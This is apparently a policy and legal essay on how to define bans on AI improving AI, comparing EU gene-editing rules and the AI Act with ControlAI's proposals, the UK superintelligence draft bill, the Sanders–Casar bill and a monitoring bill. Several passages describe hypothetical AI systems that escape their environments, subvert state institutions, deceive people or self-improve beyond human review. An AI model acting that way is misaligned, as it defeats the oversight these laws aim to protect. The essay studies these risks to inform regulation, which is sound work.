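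A similar test would be awkward to apply to AI research. Ferreira and colleagues' script-rewriting agent produced models that scored almost exactly the same as a conventional tuner's, so by that measure it was hardly new. But it was free to make changes that the tuner couldn't. A court would first have to choose whether to compare the scores or the kinds of change. The Court of Justice had an easier choice because everyone in its case was arguing about mutations.

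### Sorting plants by their DNA

The EU's governments asked the Commission to study what the 2018 ruling meant for newer techniques. Its 2021 study concluded that the GMO rules were unfit for some gene-edited plants. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) summarises the study's reasons. The required risk assessments could be disproportionate, and the rules held back useful crops. The rules were also hard to enforce, because an edited plant can have the same DNA as one that arose naturally or through ordinary breeding, and no laboratory test can then tell them apart.

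The regulation divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Category 1 plants could also occur naturally or come from conventional breeding, and most GMO rules no longer apply to them. To qualify, a plant has to meet numerical limits on how far its DNA has changed. The rest fall into category 2 and still need authorisation.

A breeder editing a tomato may substitute or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, at any one place, and may delete any number. She may make at most three such changes within one protein-coding sequence, the part of a gene that specifies a protein. She may make at most 20 changes in total per monoploid genome, which is a single set of chromosomes. A tomato has two sets, so its limit is 40, while bread wheat has six and a limit of 120. The breeder may also insert longer stretches of DNA that already exist in plants that can be crossed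 with tomatoes, as long as they don't interrupt one of the tomato's own genes in a new way.

These limits are clear, but they measure risk poorly. Changing one nucleotide in the right gene can make a plant tolerate a herbicide, while deleting thousands elsewhere may have no noticeable effect. The legislature therefore added a short list of excluded traits. A plant doesn't qualify for category 1 if the breeder intended it to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance, however few nucleotides she changed.

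The technique used to make a plant still decides whether the regulation applies, so EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* is only partly right to describe a shift towards regulating plants by their genetic makeup and not by how breeders made them. The regulation covers targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis, which is the insertion of DNA from the same or a crossable species. Older random mutagenesis keeps its exemption under the 2001 directive. A herbicide-tolerant rape plant made traditionally with chemicals is therefore exempt, while a plant with the identical mutation made with CRISPR needs authorisation. Yet according to the preamble, growing herbicide-tolerant crops badly can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique".

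Breeders do at least learn whether a plant qualifies before they release or sell it, because they must first obtain a declaration of category 1 status. For a field trial, a national authority has 30 working days to check the request, and other countries and the Commission then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the decision follows within 10 working days, for a total of about eleven weeks. The authority compares the plant with the criteria and does not assess its risks.

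The Commission may also amend the numerical limits, but only on scientific grounds, and it must first publish a report showing that they no longer reflect what can happen in nature or conventional breeding. That benchmark stays fixed, so the Commission can't raise the limits merely because breeders find them inconvenient.

Opponents have attacked both the criteria and the regulation as a whole. Claire Robinson, co-director of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, and molecular geneticist Michael Antoniou argue in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) that the criteria aren't adequate by themselves. In September 2026, GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported two legal challenges, one by the Slovak government and one by a German organic breeding association and others.

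Such challenges don't automatically suspend an EU law. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the regulation on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Gene-edited plants therefore remain subject to the 2001 directive, as the Court of Justice interpreted it, until sixteen years after Charpentier and Doudna described CRISPR.

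### Why the AI Act gave up its list

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three entries. The first was machine learning. The second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

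The Commission wanted the list in the annex to provide legal certainty by letting companies check their software against it. It planned to keep the list current by adding techniques similar to those already listed, which the proposal allowed it to do without a new law.

But the third entry covered a lot of ordinary software. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction. A program that plans delivery routes uses search and produces a recommendation. Even a tuner that tries learning rates at random uses a search method, so the proposal would probably have counted it as AI. Within weeks, the blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), on Minimize Regret, observed that the definition included everything. The blogger approved of such a broad definition, but many governments and companies did not.

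In December 2022 the member states' governments narrowed the definition to separate AI from simpler software. They kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches but dropped the statistical entry. In 2023 the Parliament proposed a definition without a list of techniques, closer to the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The final Act of 2024 follows this approach. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

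The Act's preamble attributes the change partly to a wish to match international definitions and partly to the need for flexibility as the technology develops. But the change is weak evidence that lists of techniques fail as technology advances. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and the 2021 annex already covered it because "machine learning" includes large language models. The annex's main problem was that it covered too much, which the Commission's power to add techniques would not have fixed.

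### How the examples came back

The Act required the European Commission to write guidelines on the new definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

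The autonomy requirement excludes very little. The Commission asks only for some independence from human involvement, and it considers a system independent enough even if a person must type in the input, as long as nobody specifies the output exactly. Nearly all useful software meets that standard, including the simplest hyperparameter tuner.

The definition therefore relies mostly on inference, which the European Commission calls a "key, indispensable condition", to separate AI systems from other software. The Commission's guidelines explain inference by again listing techniques. Following the Act's preamble, they name machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the first two entries of the abandoned annex. They then discuss supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, expert systems and other examples. They also include "search and optimisation methods", from the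 annex's third entry, as an example of a logic-based approach.

The Commission then had to narrow the definition. The preamble excludes simpler traditional software and systems that only follow rules written by people, but some simple systems also infer something. The guidelines exclude several kinds of these because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. One kind improves mathematical optimisation, or speeds up and approximates well-established optimisation methods, such as a model that makes a conventional physics simulation run faster. The others are basic data processing, classical heuristics such as those in older chess programs, and simple predictions such as using a past average as a forecast. For systems that support optimisation, many years of established use can suggest that they fall outside the definition, which is close to the Court's reasoning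 about mutagenesis.

It is unclear, for example, whether the definition covers hyperparameter tuners. A tuner such as TPE is a search and optimisation method, so it appears to be an AI technique under one paragraph of the guidelines. But training a neural network is mathematical optimisation, and a tuner helps it work better, so the tuner seems to fall outside the definition under another paragraph. The guidelines call for assessing each system by its own characteristics rather than applying the definition mechanically. That is reasonable for a regulator with time to investigate, but it doesn't give an engineer a quick answer.

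Lawyers at Linklaters made a similar complaint in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, writing that the guidelines leave much unclear and "ask more questions than they answer". They doubted that this matters much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to narrow categories, such as prohibited and high-risk uses, and the sophisticated software in those categories will often be AI under any reading of the definition.

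Under the 2021 proposal, software that used no technique in the annex would have escaped the law entirely, whereas now a system that the guidelines don't mention can still meet the definition. The Commission can also revise the guidelines without asking the legislature, and it intends to update them as new questions and uses arise, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition*. But a company can't safely rely on them, since a court may disagree. Under a criminal ban, a non-binding example of lawful tuning would reassure a company much less than an exemption in the statute.

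### Where the comparison with AI research is weak

Both laws are relevant to writing a ban on AI improving AI, but neither is a close match. The gene directive mostly requires permission, and the AI Act attaches few duties to most of the systems it defines as AI. A breeder who misjudges in good faith whether a technique is covered, or asks in advance, usually faces paperwork and delay. Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, an engineer who misjudged this could go to prison. A vague definition of AI was workable in Europe partly because it had little effect in most cases, whereas the definition in a ban would often decide the case.

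A record of safe use is also weaker evidence of safety in AI. Irradiating barley seeds carries roughly the same risks today as it did fifty years ago, so past experience is a fair guide. The risk of an AI tuning method depends on the improver and the target, and both keep getting more capable. Millions of harmless tuning runs on small models are little evidence that a frontier model can safely tune its own successor. A ban could still exempt methods in established use on a certain date, which would protect random search and TPE but not later language-model tuners. Such a cutoff would be convenient, but the safety record would be a poor justification for it.

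AI also has nothing like conventional breeding to serve as a benchmark. Biologists can examine many plants and estimate how many mutations arise without gene editing, which gives the limit of 20 changes some basis. Ordinary training changes nearly all of a model's weights, so counting changes would be pointless. A test of whether human engineers could have produced the same model unaided would exempt almost everything, because with enough time they perhaps could have.

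The reasons for reform differ too. Many of those who wanted new rules for gene-edited crops thought the Court had made the law too strict, and the regulation's stated aims include innovation, so its adoption doesn't prove that the old exemption was badly drafted. For traditional mutagenesis, breeders could rely on the exemption without arguing about its purpose, which is what a list is supposed to allow.

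AI research also moves faster than plant breeding. A breeder usually needs years to bring a new variety to market, and an edited tomato doesn't help to edit the next one. The French case took about 40 months from the farmers' application to the first ruling. At the speed Li reported, two research agents would have completed about 477,000 experiments in that time.

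## ControlAI's wording, from A Narrow Path to the UK bill

The campaign group ControlAI first tried to classify software partly by how it was made, as EU law does with gene-edited plants. In October 2024 it published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. One condition is that AIs must not improve AIs. AIs must also be unable to break out of the environment they run in, and developers must be able to state in advance what a system can't do.

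ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the first condition is necessary because it protects all the other safeguards. A system that can improve itself or other systems may soon get past any limits a government sets, and people couldn't keep up with changes made at machine speed.

### Software that nobody wrote

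Miotti distinguishes ordinary programs, which people write line by line, from systems such as large language models, for which engineers write only the training procedure and mathematical optimisation produces the weights. ControlAI calls the second kind found systems because their developers find them instead of designing them. Miotti singles them out because nobody has a good way to predict what they will be able to do.

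The condition applies when both the improver and the target are found systems. People may still improve AI themselves, and they may use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code. As Miotti explains it, the rule doesn't depend on a list of techniques. A court would ask how each system came about, and then how much the improver contributed to the target.

His clearest example of what he wants to prevent is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. He excluded from the ban a company using an AI system to transcribe a meeting of its AI developers, and Nvidia using AI to design chips. The definition doesn't cover chip design because a chip isn't a found system. The speech model is a found system, though, and its transcripts might help engineers a little with the next model, so transcription is exempt only because that help isn't considerable.

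The interviewer also asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write code and then uses that code to improve the company's systems. Miotti didn't settle this case, but described a spectrum on which the danger grows as people delegate more of the work to a machine they don't understand. He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using current models to speed up the engineers who build the next ones.

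Miotti would leave edge cases to the courts. Companies would need protocols against recursive self-improvement and have to teach staff why it is dangerous. Each country would run a licensing regime, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that countries enforced the conditions.

### Testing the definition

The definition handles the simplest case well. If a person writes the program that tunes a network's learning rate, the network is a found system but the tuning program isn't, so the engineer breaks no rule. Calling a process "hyperparameter" tuning also does little to help a company avoid the ban. If a language model writes the training programs that a tuner chooses from, one found system has still helped to build another.

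But suppose the engineer replaces her program with a small neural network that has learned from past training runs which settings to try next, much like the controllers in learned architecture search. It searches the same range and may pick the same learning rate. Because training produced this controller, it is a found system, and using it breaks the rule if a good learning rate counts as considerable help. The definition doesn't mention size or capability, so this is true even if the controller has only a few thousand weights and is useless for anything else.

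Even a handwritten tuner may contain a found system. Many Bayesian tuners predict the error at untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to give similar errors. The model's length scale determines how quickly the error can change as the settings change. The tuner usually sets the length scale to the value that makes the results so far most probable, and finding that value is a small optimisation. A prosecutor could argue that the fitted model is therefore a found system. The same argument would cover a trend line in a spreadsheet, because the spreadsheet calculates the slope that minimises the squared errors.

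Miotti has systems like ChatGPT in mind, and a court would probably judge the tuning program as a whole. A statute could remove the doubt by excluding systems with fewer than, say, a million fitted parameters. Few people would object that this also exempts the small learned controller.

Distillation and model-written training data are harder to exempt, because a found system's output directly trains another found system. The rule is meant to stop a frontier model from training its successor this way, but it would also stop a company from compressing an old model to fit on a phone, which does not advance the frontier.

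The usual way of training chatbots from human feedback has the same structure. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Read literally, the rule would forbid this method, though Miotti's criticism is only that it is too crude to control a superintelligence.

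The biggest loophole is that a language model can write a short, readable program that trains or tunes other models. The program fits neither of Miotti's two kinds of software, because no person wrote it and no optimisation found it directly. If an engineer runs it a year later, her company can say that the improver is just a program. A court could instead treat the language model as the improver, but then the same program would be lawful if a person wrote it and unlawful if a model did, and an inspector couldn't tell which by reading the code.

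### Too broad or too weak

Readers had already raised some of these doubts when ControlAI presented the plan on an online forum. The reader who expected the rule to be either too unpopular or too weak also thought it addressed few dangers that the other conditions missed. ControlAI replied that it had developed the idea of found systems to make the rule less burdensome. It said the rule applied to a very small subset of AI activities and did not affect most innocuous software. Another reader answered that the rule was still fairly onerous, because nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, run on weights that optimisation found.

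Both could be right, because they were measuring different things. A hospital that uses ChatGPT to draft letters isn't improving a found system, so the rule doesn't affect it. The rule puts a heavy burden on organisations that train models and almost none on anyone else. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If that counts as considerable help with the next Claude, the rule stops most of the company's work, which fits the first reader's objection that it is "too unpopular". If it doesn't count, it is hard to see what would, short of full automation.

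A third reader, who had written a rival plan, doubted that A Narrow Path could be enforced. Governments can watch large data centres, but that doesn't easily stop people from finding better algorithms. A rule about found systems has the same problem, since an engineer with a laptop can ask a chatbot for a better training method.

### The UK draft abandons the term

By 2026 ControlAI had moved from publishing plans to drafting legislation. According to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September.

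ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to its environment "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This functional definition doesn't use the idea of found systems, and it may include handwritten tuners that the older rule didn't cover. The programmer of a Bayesian tuner specifies the formula but not the settings it will try, because they depend on results she hasn't seen.

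To count as artificial superintelligence under the draft bill, a system must be able to cause serious damage to Britain's national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A prosecutor does not have to prove that damage has occurred, but does have to prove what the system could do to an army, which may change if the army improves its defences. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a separate proposal that the group supports, instead requires that a system can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system that threatened only Britain would arguably meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

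Since few people could prove such capabilities before it was too late, the draft also restricts precursors. The government would monitor suppliers and users of large amounts of computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four skills that a system can exercise without meaningful human direction: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. The draft also bans "accelerants", its term for technological or scientific objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible.

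The draft requires the Home Secretary to name one accelerant, automated AI research and development, in regulations. It defines this as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research "to a substantial extent". It then lists examples of such research, including generating hypotheses, choosing architectures, training and optimising AI systems, producing training data, designing reward mechanisms, and designing or making AI hardware. Unlike a list of exemptions, which narrows a ban, this list makes the ban clearer and may widen it.

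A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved these before each material stage. Hyperparameter tuning is not listed as an exemption, but most of it should be lawful under this test. An engineer who writes down the range of learning rates and chooses the search method has specified both in advance, whether the tuner is a formula or a trained network. A strict prosecutor could call every new tuning run a material stage, though that would stretch the meaning of "material".

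The draft therefore bans a different set of activities from *A Narrow Path*. Under the draft, GPT-4 could lawfully write most of the code for GPT-5 if a person approved each material stage beforehand, although considerable help from GPT-4 was Miotti's clearest example of what to ban. The draft also forbids a company to set out to have AI systems design AI chips with material autonomy, whereas Miotti said that ControlAI's policy didn't cover chip design. The table applies both texts to several activities, assuming for the UK draft that the AI system does a substantial part of the work.

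| Activity | *A Narrow Path*, as Miotti explained it | UK draft's ban on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| A handwritten program tunes a model's learning rate within a range that a person set | Outside | Probably outside |
| A trained network does the same tuning | Inside, if the help is considerable | Probably outside |
| A model writes training data for its successor, and a person approves each stage | Inside, if the help is considerable | Outside |
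| An assistant writes most of a new model's code, and a person approves each stage | Probably inside | Outside |
| AI designs AI chips without approval at each stage | Outside | Inside |
| Agents plan and run AI experiments without approval at each stage | Inside | Inside |

The draft sets no minimum size for the model under development, so a company that launched Li's two agents, which chose their own experiments on small collision detectors, would risk prosecution. It could argue that a person had specified the designs the agents could choose from. It might also argue that detecting collisions doesn't bring superintelligence closer, but the draft applies that test to automated AI research as an objective, not to individual projects.

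The offence is worded awkwardly. The bill defines an accelerant as an objective, and makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities "falling within the description" of that objective. This clearly covers a company that builds a research agent, but a company that rents a finished agent and sets it to work could argue that someone else had already enabled the agent to do research.

### How tuning could still be a crime

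An engineer who complies with the autonomy test could still break the law because of what her model learns to do. The draft makes it a crime to act with reckless disregard for the risk of facilitating superintelligence. A court must presume that the risk was substantial if her work led to a material improvement in one of the four skills. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence available at the time.

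Suppose she tunes the learning rate of a general-purpose model, and the new version breaks into 45% of the computers in a security test, up from 30%. An expert might well call that increase meaningful. The prosecution would still have to show that she gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. If she ignored the government's prescribed precautions and this contributed to the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. Her choice of technique matters much less here than what the model can do and how carefully she worked.

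As a precaution, developers must use "reasonable automated or systematic means" to filter out training data that could improve the four skills. A company would probably use a trained classifier, which is an AI system that selects another system's training data. The draft allows such a filter if a person specifies what to remove, though the rule about found systems could otherwise have forbidden it.

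Both the reckless offence and the ban on accelerants carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Neither good intentions nor a voluntary safety code is a defence to intentionally facilitating superintelligence.

The Home Secretary may add resources, skills and accelerants by regulation but can't remove the ones that the draft requires. Both Houses of Parliament must approve new skills. The draft seems meant to require the same for new accelerants, but the clause refers to the wrong subsection. Read literally, it leaves them under the default procedure, in which regulations stand unless either House objects. A court would probably correct such an obvious mistake, though courts are more reluctant to correct criminal laws. The ban on accelerants has no effect until the Home Secretary makes the first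 regulations, because it covers only accelerants specified in regulations.

The bill is unlikely to become law, because private members' bills, which come from individual MPs rather than the government, very rarely do (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back this one, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

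### Capability wording in the Sanders–Casar bill

In their bill, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar also define superintelligence by capability, but they compare the system with people instead of with the state. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on 3 September that the sponsors had not released the full text. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and the text and a section-by-section summary are now public.

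The definition seems to have become narrower between the early summary and the bill. The summary, from Sanders and Casar, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). For example, a system that beats people at 30 of 100 tasks, equals them at 60 and loses at 10 would probably be covered by the early wording, because it matches or exceeds them on 90 tasks, but it wouldn't be covered by the later wording, because it beats them on only 30.

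To apply either version, a court would need to know which humans to compare the system with, since a system may outperform the average adult at most tasks but the best specialists at few. The court would also need a list of tasks, and a developer could change the result by counting mathematics as fifty tasks and childcare as one.

The early summary also covered a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This wording makes it harder to evade the ban by leaving a model slightly unfinished. But a developer would have to predict how others could modify the model, including with tuning methods invented after its release.

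The bill's second definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example, which is closer to the UK draft's focus on the armed forces and police.

Neither definition mentions AI improving AI, which is covered only through the precursor characteristics. These include self-modification, a capacity to deceive people, and a capacity to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call reported that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters for something like a spam filter that learns from each correction, which arguably modifies its own functions. If self-modification is a warning sign, an official can check the filter and take no further action,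 but a ban would need an exception for it.

The bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Aguirre's proposed cap on total computation starts a hundred times higher. During the pause, no one would need to decide whether hyperparameter tuning counted as AI improving AI, because all development above the threshold would stop, including work people did by hand. Below the threshold, research agents could continue unless they produced a system one of the bans covered. After the pause, companies would submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

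Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

### The argument against defining a ban by outcome

A year before these bills, Katalina (2025), a lawyer who writes on the forum LessWrong, criticised this general approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Katalina was responding to campaigns to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Some campaigners defined the AI to be banned as any that could lead to human extinction. Katalina objected that a law has to apply before the harm occurs, and that nobody can confirm an AI meets this definition until it is too late to enforce the ban.

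She was partly answering the writer TsviBT, who had asked in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, given how often the law uses them. Katalina replied that society can survive the errors of ordinary law, even tragic ones such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter. She also expected a ban to resemble the EU AI Act, with fines as the main penalty, which companies would treat as a cost of business. She compared this to multinationals legally avoiding most of a tax, and argued that society could not accept a ban that companies "80% avoided".

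She proposed that laws instead ban measurable precursors, such as an AI's ability to copy itself or acquire resources without help, and that companies be liable whether or not they meant harm. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is a little loose, because those figures guide inspectors on how much missing material they should be able to detect and don't limit what a country may own. They also rest on physics, and nobody knows an equivalent amount for autonomy or skill at deception.

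The UK draft partly follows her advice. Its definition of superintelligence focuses on an outcome, but most prosecutions would probably concern precursors, and two of its four skills closely resemble her examples. It lacks the crisp thresholds she wanted, because "material improvement" depends on an expert's opinion, although regulations may set numerical indicators as evidence. Both bills provide for long prison sentences, so her prediction about fines doesn't apply to them.

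Other forum members disputed her premise or her remedy. One pointed out that many proposals already set limits on computing power or numbers of chips, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement does. Katalina accepted that such limits can work better than a ban on "extinction-risk AI", even though companies may get around them. Another member argued that governments should start with an overly broad definition and narrow it as they learn more, because AI companies may gain political power during a long search for the right words. The exemptions would then grow over time. This plan is reasonable if the broad definition only delays work, but much worse if engineers go to prison before it is narrowed.

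A longer reply used the US ban on assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004, as an example. Its drafters wanted to stop mass shootings without banning hunting rifles, so they listed particular models and features. The commenter thought many of these features concerned a gun's appearance, and that some hunting rifles that remained legal were more powerful than the banned guns. The ten-round magazine limit made more sense to him because it forces a gunman to stop and reload. For AI, he preferred a long list of forbidden activities plus a rule forbidding any new way to build superintelligence. Katalina answered that the companies' lawyers would look for a way around whatever text the government signed.

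One reader suggested reversing the burden of proof by defining AGI as any system except those that are verifiably incapable, such as one trained only on protein structures. This amounts to a general ban with an exemption list. A critic replied that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. Someone else answered that simple exemptions could exclude many harmless objects, such as anything that is built to a 1925 design, weighs less than a kilogram, or is made of paper. Comparable exemptions are easy to write for old or tiny AI models, but harder to write for a method such as tuning, which engineers apply to models of every size.

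### Fair notice when the penalty is prison

A lawyer in Tokyo replied that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes companies that follow the text of the law but defeat its purpose. To help honest companies, it publishes answers to questions from their lawyers, though it won't be bound by an answer that someone exploits in bad faith. An AI authority could do the same. Katalina asked whether this meant judging each case subjectively after the fact, and worried that companies would move dangerous work abroad.

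Ambiguity of this kind is much harder to defend in criminal law. The US Constitution requires a criminal statute to give fair notice and to limit how far police and prosecutors can make their own rules. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. But the Court saw no general problem with applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant had actually done.

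A ban on systems able to disempower humanity is open to a similar objection, since a jury would have to imagine how a system would behave in circumstances that have never arisen. A ban on research agents that work without human approval is easier to defend, because somebody either approved the next stage or didn't, but the engineer still needs to know what counts as a stage. American courts are more tolerant of unclear words if the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew what she was doing. The strict liability that Katalina favours would remove that requirement. She cites export controls as a precedent, but under US law an export violation without intent can lead only to civil penalties, while a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

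British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they can read it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal law to be foreseeable. Such a declaration leaves the Act in force until Parliament changes it, so an engineer in London would depend more on the Act's wording.

The UK draft offers individuals a defence, but an engineer who relies on it must prove that she did not intend to take part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offence, that she couldn't reasonably have known she was doing so, and that she took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The word "might" makes this defence weakest where the law is unclear. If lawyers disagree about whether a tuner's next trial is a "material stage", running the tuner might be an offence, and she could reasonably have known that.

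## Defining the banned conduct by autonomy

The UK draft's phrase "material autonomy" is one version of a more general test, under which AI improving AI is illegal when an AI system makes the research decisions and no person does. The test applies whatever the technique is called, and it forbids conduct close to what supporters of a ban fear. Its main difficulty is that "autonomous" can mean at least three things.

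### Running, choosing and adopting

Software may be autonomous because it runs unattended, as when an engineer starts a job in the evening and finds it finished in the morning. It may also be autonomous because it chooses what to try, as an agent does when it reads the last result and decides on the next experiment. Or it may be autonomous because a company puts its changes into the next model without reviewing them.

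A system can have any one of these features without the others. A script that retrains a spam filter every night with fixed settings runs unattended but makes no choices. An agent that suggests experiments to a scientist does make choices, but it doesn't run unattended, because the scientist launches each experiment and judges the result.

If a ban covered "autonomous" AI improving AI without defining the word, a court would probably start from its ordinary meaning, which is roughly "running without supervision". A hyperparameter tuner that tries learning rates all night fits that meaning well. It also has the other two features in a weak form, because it picks the next learning rate and may pass the best one straight to the main training run. But a research agent that redesigns the whole training process would fall outside the ban if a person approved every change.

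That approval may mean very little, even if a laboratory can truthfully tell a court that a person approved every change. Suppose its agents propose 2,000 changes a day to the code and data behind its next model, and ten reviewers each spend eight hours a day checking them. They have 2.4 minutes for each change, which is enough to check a new learning rate but not to follow a rewritten data pipeline. To spend 20 minutes on each change, the laboratory would need 84 reviewers.

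Reviewers don't always give in to this pressure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work at 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This suggests that many reviewers were still reading the code. But the resulting bottleneck kept companies from turning all their productivity gains into finished software, which gives managers a reason to hurry reviews. The Next Web reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic too.

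### A monitoring bill with an undefined adverb

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which bans nothing, relies on the same ambiguous idea. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced it in August 2026, and PRIA's legislation-tracking page *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists it as H.R. 10180. Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, 2026), the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their capability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct" research on, or development of, an AI system.

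The bill doesn't define "autonomously" or either of the verbs it modifies. "Autonomously facilitate" is especially odd, since facilitating something usually means helping someone else do it. A tuner that runs overnight and a chatbot that answers an engineer's question about optimisers both arguably facilitate AI development autonomously.

The sponsors have explained the phrase differently. Rep. George Whitesides's office refers to systems that conduct research "on their own", while Rep. Pat Harrigan's office refers to research "with limited human involvement" (*Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI*, 2026). An agent that consults a scientist once a day fits Harrigan's description but probably not Whitesides's.

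Under the bill, the director could sign an agreement for NIST to test a frontier system before its release only if the agreement required the developer to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to create the system. The director might, for example, ask for a metric that the company already keeps, an estimate of how much of this use happened "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. This disclosure requirement doesn't include the word "autonomously", so it also covers the use of a coding assistant when a programmer has read every line it wrote. NIST would separately have to test whether the new system could do AI research autonomously. That test would show what the system can do, but enforcing a ban on conduct would require evidence of what the company had done with it.

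The phrase "without human review" concerns only how a company adopts results, regardless of who chose the experiments or whether anyone was present. The laboratory with ten hurried reviewers could report that 0% of its AI use went without review. A rival that studied a tenth of its changes carefully and skipped the rest would report 90%, though it might understand its model better. NIST could discover this difference only by reading how each company had reached its estimate.

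This vagueness does little harm in the monitoring bill, which contains no penalties and doesn't require developers to sign agreements with NIST. But if Congress copied "autonomously facilitate or conduct" into a criminal ban, an engineer who left an automated tuner running overnight would have to guess whether she was breaking the law.

### Approval, assistance and understanding

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for more human involvement. Scientists agreed on its red lines in Beijing that March at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on how to prevent AI catastrophes. Under the statement, an AI system should not "be able to" replicate or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Self-improvement includes creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the statement covers a model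 that builds its own successor, which Khanna's description of models that self-improve may not cover.

A person must both approve and assist, so a reviewer who only clicks a button hasn't done enough. But the statement doesn't specify how much assistance is needed. An engineer who tells a model to improve itself and gives it 10,000 chips has explicitly approved the project and arguably assisted it, even if the model does everything else.

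The wording handles ordinary tuning fairly well. A tuning program helps to create a network with far greater abilities than its own, but an engineer approves and assists by setting the range and starting the program. The words "be able to" cause more trouble because they restrict what a system could do, not only what it does. A model that can write training code and rent computers may fall under the ban even if it has never tried to improve itself. Its developer would have to argue that access controls make it unable to act alone.

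Other statements are less strict. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). A person can oversee a system by watching a dashboard, without approving anything in advance. A legislature that replaced "approval" with "oversight" could therefore legalise much of what the Beijing statement opposes.

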